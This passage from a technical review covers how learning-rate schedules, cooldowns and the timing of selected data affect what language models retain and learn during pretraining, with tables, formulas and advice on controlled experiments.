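| 3.3 billion | 76.7% | 98.6% |

A correlation of 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds because it measures only shape. A prediction can have a perfect correlation and still be badly wrong about the depth of the valley. Using the same m for every run already gave a correlation of 84.1 percent for the 610-million-weight models, and making m depend on τ alone raised it to 97.7 percent. The rule also depends somewhat on the schedule. When C, a and b were fitted on linear decay, the correlation for cosine runs was 94.2 percent. Refitting on cosine runs raised it to 97.8 percent.

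The next table shows the best-retained point that the formula gives for the example run from the previous section, where τ is 0.33. The values of m are illustrative.

| Schedule | Highest coefficient | Lowest TREC, m = 1 | Lowest TREC, m = 3 | Lowest TREC, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% of run | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WSD, linear cooldown over last 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Linear to 10% of peak | 50% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
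| Linear to zero | 42% | 72% | 86% | 91% |

Under linear decay to zero, the coefficients are highest before the middle of the run, but the model probably best retains data from much later. Under WSD, the model best retains data seen at or just after the start of the cooldown, for all three values of m.

The discount nearly disappears in continued pretraining. Bergsma and colleagues trained two models of 3.9 billion weights on the same 18 billion tokens with identical settings, one starting from random weights and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The two runs had the same coefficients but very different curves. In the run with earlier training, t was already about 0.98 at the start of the new stage, so t^m stayed close to 1 and the curve followed the coefficients. The coefficients alone are therefore a fair guide to retention within a short stage that follows long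 pretraining.

The formula also suggests that a model would retain all its data about equally well if the learning rate fell steeply from early in the run, which would cancel the discount on early data. But lowering the learning rate that quickly gives worse models, and Bergsma and colleagues conclude that some forgetting is useful in pretraining.

### Overfitting to the last batches

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues measured the same kind of curve for models with 610 million weights, trained on 80 tokens per weight. Models with a higher learning rate late in training fit the late batches better. Those trained with a constant rate or with decay to 10 percent of the peak strongly overfit to the end of the data, predicting those batches much better than comparable text. The model whose learning rate fell to zero did not, and it had its lowest loss on batches from slightly before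 the end.

Bergsma and colleagues point out that Alex Graves noticed in 2013 that text generated by neural networks resembled the last sequences in their training data. They add that this recency effect depends on the learning-rate schedule and is strongest when the learning rate is still well above zero at the last step. When the learning rate decays to zero, the model retains later data better through most of the run, but retention falls again for data seen in the last stretch. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that the final steps of such a run may be a poor place for the best or most recent documents.

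### Verbatim memorization

Researchers who worry about privacy and copyright use a stricter test of retention, called extraction. They give the model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues with the exact original text. This succeeds for only a small part of the data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results for Olmo 3 on 1,000 prompts, with about ten continuations each. The model reproduced passages that occurred once in the training data in 0.2 percent of continuations. The rate was 0.9 percent for passages that occurred two to nine times and 2.8 percent for those that occurred ten or more times.

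When rates are this low, it is hard to detect whether an example's position in training matters, which may explain a conflict in the literature. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Pythia, a family of open models, in which Biderman and colleagues found that memorized sequences were scattered through training almost at random, so training order had little effect. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect differences that appear in the loss. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, a review from Stanford, supports this. It compares language models to parchment that scribes have erased and reused, with every training example still present but the early ones fainter.

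*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) found a strong recency effect when it measured extraction. It examined checkpoints of OLMo-2 13B from pretraining, the cooldown and model merging (averaging the weights of several models). For each checkpoint, it measured the probability the model gives to a training sequence and whether the sequence can be extracted from a prefix. Data from the cooldown was significantly more extractable than earlier data, even though the model had seen it fewer times in total. This agrees with the TREC that Bergsma and colleagues predicted for the same model from its published settings. That curve has a narrow valley over about the last 5.7 percent of training, where the developers had put their selected data.

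Position in training may not be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2's cooldown data also differed in content from the earlier data. Text with repeated formats or standard solutions to math problems might be easier to extract wherever it appeared in training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) also found that extraction works best with short prefixes from the very beginning of the model's input window and is much less successful when the prefix starts even slightly later. Extraction rates could therefore differ between two stages of training just because their documents began at different places in the window. A firmer test would put the same documents in the cooldown of one run and earlier in another.

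The OLMo-2 study also found that loss and extraction can disagree. The merged models' losses suggested less overfitting, but extraction was often more successful on them than on any of the models that were averaged. A developer who wants to know whether a model can reproduce a document therefore has to try extracting it, since loss alone may be misleading.

A broader approach tracks retention through the whole run. Bergsma and colleagues describe work from 2024 by Lesci, Meister and colleagues, who estimated the causal effect of training on a given batch on the model's performance on that batch at each later checkpoint. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in performance on the batch and subtracts the change over the same period on batches the model has not yet trained on, which removes general improvement. The estimates form a grid with a row for each batch and a column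 for each checkpoint, and a TREC corresponds to the final column. In the Pythia models, memorization depended on the learning rate, the order of the data and the size of the model. Pythia thus shows an effect of order when researchers measure changes in performance instead of counting exact copies.

Model size complicates comparisons. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models memorize training data faster and forget less of it as training continues. Bergsma and colleagues found valleys of similar depth at every model size when tokens per weight were held constant. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger model trained on the same dataset has fewer tokens per weight, and fewer tokens per weight gave deeper valleys.

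### How models forget facts

A model can retain a fact without being able to reproduce the document that stated it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models retain new facts during pretraining. According to Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, the researchers restarted training from public Olmo checkpoints, inserted passages with new information into the original training data, and tracked how well the model knew that information over time. Because they controlled when the model saw each passage, they could separate learning from later forgetting.

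Researchers found a power-law relationship between forgetting and the number of training steps since the model last saw the fact, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. The model forgets about as much between 100 and 200 steps after the last exposure as it does between 10,000 and 20,000. The AdamW coefficients fall much more slowly at first. In the example run with a constant learning rate, an update still has 99.7 percent of its original coefficient after 100 steps. Weight decay has barely begun to act by then, so most of the early forgetting must come from new updates that interfere with the fact.

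So a fact's exact position matters a lot within the last few thousand steps of training, but a fact placed 40 percent of the way through a long run is probably retained almost as well as one placed at 50 percent. This pattern changes during a cooldown, because the falling learning rate makes later updates too small to interfere much with what the model learned earlier.

Chang and colleagues also found that models that had already trained on more data were not significantly better at acquiring and keeping facts. This makes it less likely that the recency effect occurs because a more mature model learns more from each document. A better explanation, at least for facts, is that late data is followed by less interference.

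### Early data and other measures of influence

Estimates differ on how much early data influences the final model. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to the final model, taking the order of training into account. They found high influence during warmup, then a long period of low influence, then a gradual rise toward the end. Bergsma and colleagues see this pattern as conflicting with their own results and propose the TREC as a check on such estimates.

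Both results could be correct, because the two methods measure different things. A TREC shows whether the finished model still predicts a particular batch unusually well, but it doesn't measure any influence that early data had on later updates.

### Why retained text is weak evidence about dispositions

A model can predict a document well without acting as the document recommends. Pretraining data includes arguments for honesty and convincing dialogue by liars, and a good language model predicts both well.

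Suppose a developer puts 10,000 essays on why an assistant should admit its mistakes into the last tenth of a pretraining run, and the finished model has an unusually low loss on them. The model may have learned the essays' vocabulary, their structure or the claim that assistants admit mistakes. It could have learned all of these and still deny an error when a user points one out. Extraction tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the text a model can reproduce when prompted is a poor guide to what it tends to write. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Olmo 3 produced significantly less memorized text without a prefix than when given the start of a training passage.

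A model that retains documents better doesn't necessarily predict new documents of the same kind better. Bergsma and colleagues inserted 1.3 billion tokens of math-heavy text into continued pretraining of their 3.9-billion-weight model, at three peak learning rates. At the highest rate, the model retained the inserted text best, as shown by the deepest valley, but had the worst loss on held-out mathematical text, worse than before continued pretraining began. They speculate that the high rate pushed the model toward memorization or shallower features. If a model can retain math documents while getting worse at predicting new ones, then retaining documents about honesty is weak evidence that it will behave honestly.

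A TREC also can't rule out that a batch had a lasting effect. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens used in most of these experiments, a model that guesses at random has a loss of about 10.8. The finished models with 610 million weights typically had losses below 3, both on their training data and on unseen text. Nearly all of what they learned therefore applies to text in general. A TREC leaves this out because it shows only how much better the model does on some batches than on others. For example, a model learns grammar partly from early batches and keeps it, even though its loss on those batches ends up no lower than on new text. A disposition that many documents teach could likewise last after the model has forgotten every one of those documents.

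These measurements are more useful for rejecting a claim about late data than for confirming one. Suppose the learning rate was so low during the last stretch of training that the coefficients were close to zero and the TREC had returned to the level of unseen text. The weights then barely changed, and documents in that stretch are very unlikely to have given the model a new disposition. Documents in an early stretch with the same high loss may still have shaped the model, because early documents can also act through later updates.

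## Separating the effect of the cooldown from the effect of its data

Lowering the learning rate improves a model by itself, so a model may retain its last documents well without owing its late improvement to them. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained a model with 210 million weights on a single dataset. They kept the rate constant until step 26,400, then lowered it to zero over another 6,600 steps. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text dropped sharply once the rate began to fall, although the data had not changed. A developer who had switched to selected documents at step 26,400 could easily have attributed the drop to those documents.

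### Why the loss falls when the data stays the same

Wen and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the loss, treating each setting of the weights as a place on a map and the loss as its height. They conjecture that pretraining takes place in a long, steep-sided valley with a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill. (Formally, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature.) Each batch contains different text, so each gradient points in a slightly different direction, and the weights bounce between the sides of the valley as they drift downstream. A high learning rate makes the bounces larger but also speeds up the drift. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the weights settle near the river.

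A simplified calculation for plain gradient descent shows why a run needs both phases. Along the river, where the slope is g, a step of size ηg lowers the loss by about ηg². Across the valley, let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one batch to the next. If the steps are small enough for training to be stable, the bouncing raises the loss on average by about

extra loss ≈ ησ²/4

Halving the learning rate therefore halves both the speed along the river and the extra loss. But progress along the river adds up over the whole run, while the extra loss depends only on the recent learning rate, so it makes sense to keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it at the end. AdamW rescales its gradients, so its constants differ, but the same trade-off applies.

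Suppose that bouncing adds 0.10 to the loss at the peak rate, and that drifting downstream lowers the loss by 0.002 every 1,000 steps. Another 10,000 steps at the peak rate would lower the loss by 0.02. A linear cooldown to zero over the same steps would lower it by only 0.01 through drift, because the average rate is half as high, but would also remove the 0.10 from bouncing. The loss would fall by 0.11 in total, over five times as much, even though the documents are the same.

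Wen and colleagues tested this picture by mixing the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. The loss fell and then rose between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly from the earlier to the later of two checkpoints from the cooldown. Dremov and colleagues also plotted the loss around their models during the cooldown and found a similar shape. The valley remains a conjecture, and a real network probably has many gently sloping directions instead of a single river. The valley picture is compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' explanation that a falling rate averages out more of the noise between batches.

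The cooldown may improve some predictions more than others. Nearly every document continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", so nearly all examples push the weights in the same direction, whereas documents continue "She decided to" in many ways, so the examples push in conflicting directions. Wen and colleagues found that a toy model, which predicts each token from the one before it, learns the predictable tokens while the learning rate is constant, and that the cooldown mainly improves its predictions of the uncertain ones.

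The steep sides come from text that is hard to predict, as a choice between two tokens shows. If one token has probability q, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when both tokens are equally likely but only about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 percent. The variance of the gradient noise is also q(1 − q), so the bouncing is also strongest where the text is least predictable.

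A cooldown on ordinary text might affect a model's dispositions. Documents often leave open whether a character will admit a mistake or make an excuse, so the cooldown could change how often the model predicts each. This is speculation, but if it is right, a change in behavior during the cooldown doesn't have to come from new documents.

The model also keeps learning from the text during the cooldown. Wen and colleagues used this in a variant of WSD that continues training from the cooled checkpoint instead of returning to the one before the cooldown. Across models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, this variant reached a lower held-out loss than ordinary WSD for the same compute.

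### Cooldown length, shape and optimizer settings

The size of the improvement depends on how the developer lowers the rate. Wen and colleagues found that the exact length of the cooldown made little difference as long as it was near 10 percent of the run and did not begin just after a spike in the loss. *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)* reports runs that trained a 0.5-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens. In those runs, a peak rate of 8 × 10⁻³ gave much better results than 8 × 10⁻⁴, and at the higher peak, WSD improved as the cooldown got longer. But a shorter cooldown worked better when the rate had already been falling gradually through the main phase. This pattern fits the river-valley account, since a higher rate just before the cooldown leaves more bouncing to remove.

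The shape of the cooldown also matters. Dremov and colleagues found that held-out perplexity closely followed the learning-rate curve on its way down, but that different shapes ended at different values. To find out why, they trained nine models for each shape, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same documents in different orders. They then split the gap between these models and a better reference model into two parts:

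bias = loss of the averaged model − loss of the reference model

variance = average loss of the nine models − loss of the averaged model

The averaged model's weights are the mean of the nine models' weights. The reference is a similar average of models that had a much longer cooldown on the same documents. Shapes that kept the rate high for longer had lower bias but higher variance, because training explored more and the models ended up further apart. The total of bias and variance was lowest for the square-root cooldown and for a shape that dropped immediately to 70 percent of the constant rate and then fell linearly to zero.

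AdamW's settings during the cooldown made about as much difference as the cooldown's shape. Raising β₂, which makes the optimizer average squared gradients over more steps, helped consistently. If two groups use different cooldown shapes or β₂ values, those choices alone may explain a difference between their models, whatever data each used.

The cooldown's shape also affects which documents the model retains. Dremov and colleagues re-evaluated their models on old batches and found the same pattern as Bergsma and colleagues. The models retained almost nothing from the final steps, when the learning rate was near zero, but the details of the pattern depended strongly on the cooldown's shape.

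### When the learning rate and the data change together

Many developers lower the learning rate and change the data at the same time. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained a Tamil-English model this way on 50 billion tokens. For the first 43.5 billion, the rate stayed at 3 × 10⁻⁴ after warmup. Over the last 6.5 billion, it fell linearly to a tenth of that. For this last stage, they also changed the data, cutting the number of datasets from 63 to 27 and adding instruction data that made up 23 percent of the stage, and they doubled the context length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The training loss dropped at the start of the stage, but Kumaresan and colleagues note that the loss curve cannot be used to determine how much each of the three changes contributed.

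The loss on held-out text doesn't separate the two effects either. It was 2.441 at the end of the constant phase, 2.080 after 1,000 steps of the new stage and 1.903 at the end. After those 1,000 steps, the learning rate was still at 93 percent of its peak, but two-thirds of the apparent drop had already happened, so the falling rate probably explains little of that early part. The new data may not explain it either, because Kumaresan and colleagues used different held-out text for the two stages, and the second set may be easier to predict. They warn that the losses are not comparable.

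Repeating the final stage with the old data and the old text length would have cost roughly $570, since that stage took 17.6 of the run's 147.7 training hours. The run cost $4,765, so adding a repeat would have exceeded the $5,000 limit. Fully separating the effects of all three changes would take eight versions of the stage, one for each combination of changes present or absent.

The same problem affects *IMU-1*. In the second stage of training, the learning rate began to fall and the quality filters became stricter. The threshold for educational web pages, for example, rose from 2.75 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. The average benchmark score went from 0.461 to 0.522, but the model had also seen another 28 billion tokens by then.

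Scores can jump even when neither the learning rate nor the data mixture changes. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.9-billion-weight Index model, its scores on C-Eval and MMLU stayed around 27 and 26 for the first trillion tokens. Over the next 200 billion, they rose to about 36 and 33, though the data mixture and learning rate stayed the same. Li and colleagues cannot explain the jump. If they had introduced selected data at one trillion tokens, that data would have seemed to cause a large improvement.

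The Index models also show how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In a model card, Bilibili, the company that developed them, gives an average score of 41.47 on six benchmarks for the model before its cooldown. After Li and colleagues' cooldown without instruction data, the average on the same benchmarks was 49.55. After the one with instruction data, it was 58.27. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the instruction data with 16.8 points, when it added 8.7. The other 8.1 came from some combination of the lower rate, a larger share of books and papers, and more training. (This assumes that both cooldowns started from the checkpoint in the model card, or one much like it.)

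### The two-by-two control

To separate the two effects, an experimenter can start from one checkpoint and train four versions of the last stretch, with every combination of constant or falling rate and ordinary or selected data. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Ordinary data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 40 | 44 |
| Cooldown | 50 | 57 |

With ordinary data, the cooldown adds 10 points. At a constant rate, the selected data adds 4. The interaction is the amount by which the cooldown changes the effect of the data:

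interaction = (cooldown, selected − cooldown, ordinary) − (constant, selected − constant, ordinary)

The interaction here is (57 − 50) − (44 − 40) = 3, so the full gain of 17 points is 10 from the cooldown, 4 from the data and 3 from combining them. If the interaction were zero, the selected data would add as many points with a cooldown as without one, and if it were negative, the data would add fewer points with a cooldown.

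A developer who has already decided to use a cooldown needs only the bottom row, which shows that the selected data adds 7 points. The top row is also needed to claim that the data works especially well because the learning rate is falling.

Interactions are hard to measure because all four scores contribute noise. If the score in each cell varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two cells has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, and the interaction has one of 2s. With s = 1 and one run per cell, the interaction of 3 in the example is 1.5 standard deviations from zero, so it could easily be chance. Four runs per cell would halve the noise and make the same result fairly convincing.

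Whether the cooldown and its data interact can also depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose that selected documents double the odds that a model admits a mistake. A rate of 2 percent would rise to about 4 percent, and a rate of 20 percent would rise to about 33 percent. If the cooldown by itself had raised the rate from 2 to 20 percent, the interaction would be large in percentage points but absent in odds, because the documents double the odds either way. For behaviors that start out rare, experimenters should probably report both scales.

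### The Index experiment

Li and colleagues' comparison of cosine and WSD, with and without more curated data at the end, is also a two-by-two experiment. Both schedules lower the learning rate, so it tests whether the schedule changes the value of the data, not what a cooldown is worth. Li and colleagues state only the best score in the text and show the other three in a chart, but their description of the results is enough to determine the sign of the interaction:

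| | Usual mixture | More curated data in the last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | C | slightly below C |
| WSD | below 38.10 | 38.10 |

In these four runs, the curated data helped under WSD and hurt under cosine, so the interaction (the effect under WSD minus the effect under cosine) is positive. Its size can't be calculated from the text. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on one trillion tokens and found that schedules without added curated data ended with similar benchmark scores. If the two runs here without added curated data also scored the same, the interaction equals the gap between the two runs with it.

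The result warrants caution. Li and colleagues describe one run per combination and give no estimate of the variation between runs. The average covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25. Three of the six are broad exams, and even the 1.9-billion-weight model scored barely above chance on two of them during its first trillion tokens of training. If the four runs used the smaller model, as seems likely, most of the differences between them probably come from the other three benchmarks.

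Li and colleagues conjecture that the cosine run's learning rate was too low for the model to adapt. The AdamW coefficients are consistent with this, since they give the last tenth of training much less weight under cosine than under WSD. That difference would easily explain why curated data helped less under cosine.

It's less clear why the curated data would make the cosine run worse. If these runs also used a trillion tokens, the last tenth was 100 billion, or about 1,000 tokens per weight. That seems like enough for the model to adapt, even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the final value in Li and colleagues' illustration of the schedules. Random variation could explain a slightly lower score. The curated text also replaced other text, which may have been more useful for some of the benchmarks.

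If the conjecture is right and the model was still adapting when training stopped, its loss on held-out curated text should have been falling quickly at the end. Continuing both cosine runs at their final learning rate should also let the one with more curated data overtake the other. An experimenter could also raise the rate before introducing the curated data, as Olmo 3's developers did before midtraining, and compare that with the same increase on the usual mixture. Li and colleagues say they plan further experiments. George Grigorev's *IMU-1* cites 2025 work by Luo and colleagues, who varied the order of training data, as evidence that WSD combines well with changes in the mixture.

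### Testing a claim that late data caused a behavior

Suppose a developer reports that a model admits its mistakes more often because its cooldown included documents about honesty. The most important comparison is with a model that started from the same checkpoint and went through the same cooldown on unchanged data. Both models should then go through identical post-training and answer the same test questions. Comparing against the checkpoint from before the cooldown is not enough, because the lower learning rate and the additional training could each have changed the behavior.

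The two cooldowns should also use the same number of tokens, batch size, text length, and optimizer settings. The honesty documents replace other text, so the control needs ordinary documents in those positions. If the developer repeats a small set of honesty documents, the control should repeat a set of the same size.

When the data is meant to teach a disposition such as honesty, it would be useful to add a control that uses documents in the same format about something else. If the honesty documents are conversations with an assistant, the control could use conversations with an assistant about cooking. A model trained on the honesty conversations might do better on an honesty test just because it has learned to answer as an assistant. If the cooking conversations produce the same improvement, the honesty content wasn't responsible.

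Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, or at least with the documents in different orders. Dremov and colleagues found that order alone leads to different models, and that the differences are larger when the learning rate stays high for longer. Runs with a constant rate or a late, steep cooldown may therefore need more repeats than runs with an early, gradual decline. Starting all of them from one checkpoint takes little compute, since each repeats only the last stretch of training, but it leaves out variation from earlier training. A result that appears in cooldowns from two separately trained models is stronger evidence than one from twice as many cooldowns of a single model.

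If the model with honesty documents still behaves differently after all this, the documents probably caused the difference. Testing whether their late position mattered also requires a run with the same documents placed early.

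## Deciding when selected data enters and when the learning rate falls

A common rule in pretraining is to save the best data for the cooldown. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small open model for European languages, describes an example. Its developers kept the learning rate constant after warmup, then lowered it linearly to zero over the last 10 percent of training. High-quality data made up 30 percent of the mixture during this phase, a share they chose after trying several mixtures. The loss dropped sharply, and they credit the new data, although a falling learning rate causes such a drop by itself.

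Most of the early evidence for the rule dates from 2024. Hu and colleagues' MiniCPM models did better with selected data in the cooldown, and Meta found that GSM8K's training problems helped its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Bergsma and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues, who tried several starting points for a high-quality mixture and got the best results when it filled the last 40 percent of training. The developers of OLMo 2 13B used such a mixture for only the last 5.7 percent. All of this favors the later part of a run, but the two fractions differ widely. More recent experiments, which vary the position of the data and the learning-rate schedule separately, show that the best choice for one depends on the other.

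### Moving the same documents through a run

To isolate the effect of when data appears in training, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture with no GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a mixture with 30 percent GitHub code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of the run. They compared the finished models' losses on held-out text from the code-rich mixture.

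The experiments used three learning-rate schedules: a sudden drop to 1 percent of the peak after 70 percent of training, linear decay to 10 percent of the peak, and linear decay to zero. Under all three, the code-rich data worked best in the tenth of training where the training re-evaluation curve (TREC) was lowest. With the sudden drop, that tenth came before the drop, whereas the usual rule would have put the data in the last tenth, when the weights hardly move. Placing the data in the best tenth also worked better than spreading it evenly over the run.

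Dividing a run into tenths is too coarse to test whether the very last steps of a decay to zero are a poor place for selected data. Bergsma and colleagues tested this while continuing to pretrain their 3.9-billion-weight model, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero. They placed the 1.3 billion tokens of math-heavy text either halfway through the 18-billion-token stage or at the end. The halfway placement gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical web text at all three peak rates.

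This result is unsurprising. The block fills about 7 percent of the stage, so, ignoring warmup, its summed learning rate is about 14 times as large when it is centered on the midpoint as when it comes at the end. The experiment is therefore evidence against using selected data while the learning rate is close to zero, but not against using it late in general.

The gains were small, as expected when the inserted text made up 0.14 percent of all training. Bergsma and colleagues also inserted the same text about 97 percent of the way through the original pretraining run, where they predicted the TREC would be lowest. This matched the best continued-pretraining result without a second rise in the learning rate or any extra training.

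A developer can use a TREC to place data within a fixed schedule, but needs other evidence to choose the schedule. Bergsma and colleagues found that a lower TREC in one configuration than in another was only a weak sign that selected data would help more there.

### Sorting a whole run by quality

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, varied both the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text. A small classifier scored each document by its similarity to sources such as instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. Some models saw the documents in random order, and others from the lowest score to the highest. They then measured the models' loss on held-out text with high scores.

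At a constant learning rate, sorting the data from worst to best gave a clearly lower loss than shuffling it. Sorting from best to worst was harmful, and the loss rose as training went on. Under WSD with a cooldown to 0.3 percent of the peak learning rate, most of sorting's advantage disappeared. Under cosine decay, sorted data did worse than shuffled data.

Luo and colleagues then varied the length of the WSD cooldown from zero to 37 percent of training, and its final learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to the peak of 3 × 10⁻³. Sorting helped less when the cooldown was longer or the final rate was lower. Their explanation is that sorting puts the best data where an ordinary schedule takes its smallest steps.

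A developer who sorts the data should therefore lower the learning rate less. Training on shuffled data worked best with a final rate close to zero, while training on sorted data worked best with a final rate of about 10⁻³, a third of the peak. Sorting beat shuffling when each used its best final rate. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from sorting because they tested it under schedules tuned for shuffled data.

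The benchmark scores are less clear than the losses:

| Schedule | Shuffled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD, final rate 10⁻⁵ | 50.56 | 50.34 |

These are averages over eight benchmarks. Under cosine, sorting raised the average even though it worsened the loss. Under WSD, the small deficit comes entirely from ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, where the score fell by 3.3 points. Sorting raised the average on the other seven by 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily be noise, so the losses are probably better evidence.

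Luo and colleagues also tested a two-phase run with average web text first and better text second, again under WSD with a final rate near zero. Sorting only the second phase raised the average score from 47.49 to 47.57, while sorting all the documents as one set raised it to 48.01. The order of documents within the second phase therefore made little difference at such a low final rate. The next section covers the larger gains they got by averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate.

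### When replay helps and when it hurts

Luo and colleagues sorted web text by a quality score, but midtraining usually adds a different kind of text, such as mathematics or code. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that add a different kind of text. The main model had 630 million weights and had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10, 25 or about 48 percent were mathematical web text. They ran similar tests on a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion weights.

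Since they fixed both the total number of tokens and the number of selected tokens, adding replay meant introducing the selected tokens earlier. Suppose 10 percent of the tokens are selected. Without replay, the selected tokens fill the last 10 percent of the stage. If half of each batch is ordinary text, the selected tokens enter when 20 percent of the stage remains.

The best amount of replay depended on the learning rate:

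- When the rate fell throughout the stage, mixing in ordinary text gave a lower loss on held-out mathematics than saving all the selected data for the end. It also lowered the loss on ordinary text.
- When the rate stayed constant, the same mixing raised the loss on mathematics. The best result came from a final stretch of selected data alone.
- When the rate began to fall as the selected data entered, a final stretch of selected data alone was again best.

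These results held for both models and for every budget of selected data. When the decay began mattered more than the amount of replay. Even with the best mixture, a learning rate that fell throughout the stage gave a higher loss on mathematics than one that began to fall when the selected data entered.

The learning rate summed over the selected data explains most of this. The table gives this sum as a percentage of what the whole stage would total at the peak rate. It assumes that selected data makes up 10 percent of the stage and that the learning rate decays linearly to zero.

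| Share of selected data after it enters | Part of the stage it covers | Constant rate | Rate falls throughout | Rate falls from entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Last 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50% | Last 20% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 25% | Last 40% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | All of it | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Replay changes the sum only when the learning rate falls throughout training, in which case it can raise the sum tenfold. Under the other two schedules, introducing the selected data earlier doesn't raise the sum, and it means more ordinary text follows the first selected documents.

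### The quadratic model behind these results

The researchers also analyzed a simplified model in which the same trade-off can be calculated exactly. Each feature the network can learn is a number θ with a loss of ½λθ², so the loss is lowest when θ is zero, and λ sets how quickly training moves θ toward zero. The network learns some features from both ordinary and selected data, and the rest from only one of the two. Gradient noise disturbs every feature at every step.

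Only the features that selected data alone teaches depend on when that data enters. Let γ(t) be the share of selected data at time t, and let R(s) be the summed learning rate that the model applies to selected data after time s:

R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t) · γ(t) dt

The expected final loss from one such feature is then

½λθ₀² · e^(−2λR(0)) + ½λhν · ∫₀ᵀ η(s)² · e^(−2λR(s)) ds

Here θ₀ is the feature's starting error, ν is the variance of the noise and h is the time between steps. The first term is the part of the starting error that training has not removed. It depends only on R(0), the sum over the whole stage, which the table above shows. The second term is the noise that remains at the end. Noise from time s shrinks only if selected data comes after it.

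At a constant learning rate, R(0) is the same wherever the selected data goes, so its placement affects only the noise. Selected data can remove only noise that came before it, and putting it all last makes R(s) as large as possible at every s. It is therefore optimal to save all the selected data for a final stretch with no other data mixed in.

When the learning rate falls during training, moving some selected data earlier increases R(0), so the model removes more of its starting error, but less selected data remains to remove later noise. For linear decay, saving all the selected data for the end is provably suboptimal if the rate would already be below about 63 percent of its peak when that data began. Under stronger assumptions and with a long enough run, the best plan has three stages: ordinary data, then a mixture in which the share of selected data rises as the rate falls, then selected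 data alone.

The model omits some things that matter in practice. It uses plain gradient descent without weight decay, and training on ordinary data does not systematically change the features that only selected data teaches, so only random noise can undo what the network learned from the selected documents. In a real network, later text interferes with earlier learning, which would favor placing the selected data somewhat later than the model implies.

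### Starting the cooldown after the data enters

Keeping the learning rate high for a while after the selected data enters, and then lowering it, should give that data large steps and still remove noise at the end. The researchers tested this in 19 experiments with different models, budgets and mixtures. In each one, they held the data schedule fixed and varied when the rate began to fall. The best cooldown always covered only the last 10 to 40 percent of the training that remained after the selected data entered. It gave a lower loss on selected text than either a constant rate or a rate that began to fall as soon as the data entered.

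| Model | Selected data enters all at once | Share of selected data rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 630 million weights | Last 40% of the window | Last 20% |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion weights | Last 20% | Last 10% |

Introducing the same amount of data gradually takes a window twice as long, so the two figures for each model correspond to about the same number of steps. For the mixture-of-experts model, the best percentages stayed the same when the researchers changed the length of the stage or replaced mathematics with code. For the dense model, the figure for abrupt entry stayed the same when they added replay.

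The quadratic model gives the same order, at least when selected data is a small share of a long run. During the long ordinary phase, noise builds up in the features that the model can learn only from selected data. Large steps on the first selected documents remove that noise, and a short cooldown then removes the noise that the large steps leave.

These percentages minimize the loss on the selected text, but developers usually care about other text too. For the dense model with the smallest budget and no replay, 40 percent of the window is about 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the model's total training. Hu and colleagues found that a cooldown over 2.5 percent of a run was too short to get the full drop in loss. When the learning rate was constant or began to fall only when the selected data entered, mixtures that lowered the loss on mathematics usually raised it on ordinary text.

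Adding selected data gradually has an advantage in mixture-of-experts models. Training penalizes these models if some of their experts receive far more tokens than others. An abrupt switch to mathematics data caused a spike in this penalty, which a gradual switch largely avoided.

### Using smaller batches for selected data

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, approach the same problem through batch size. A larger batch averages out more noise, so raising the batch size late in training works much like lowering the learning rate. They define high-quality data as data with less random error in it, and derive the following law for a simplified regression model, up to constant factors:

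excess loss ≈ T^(−s) + η · ∫₀ᵀ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt

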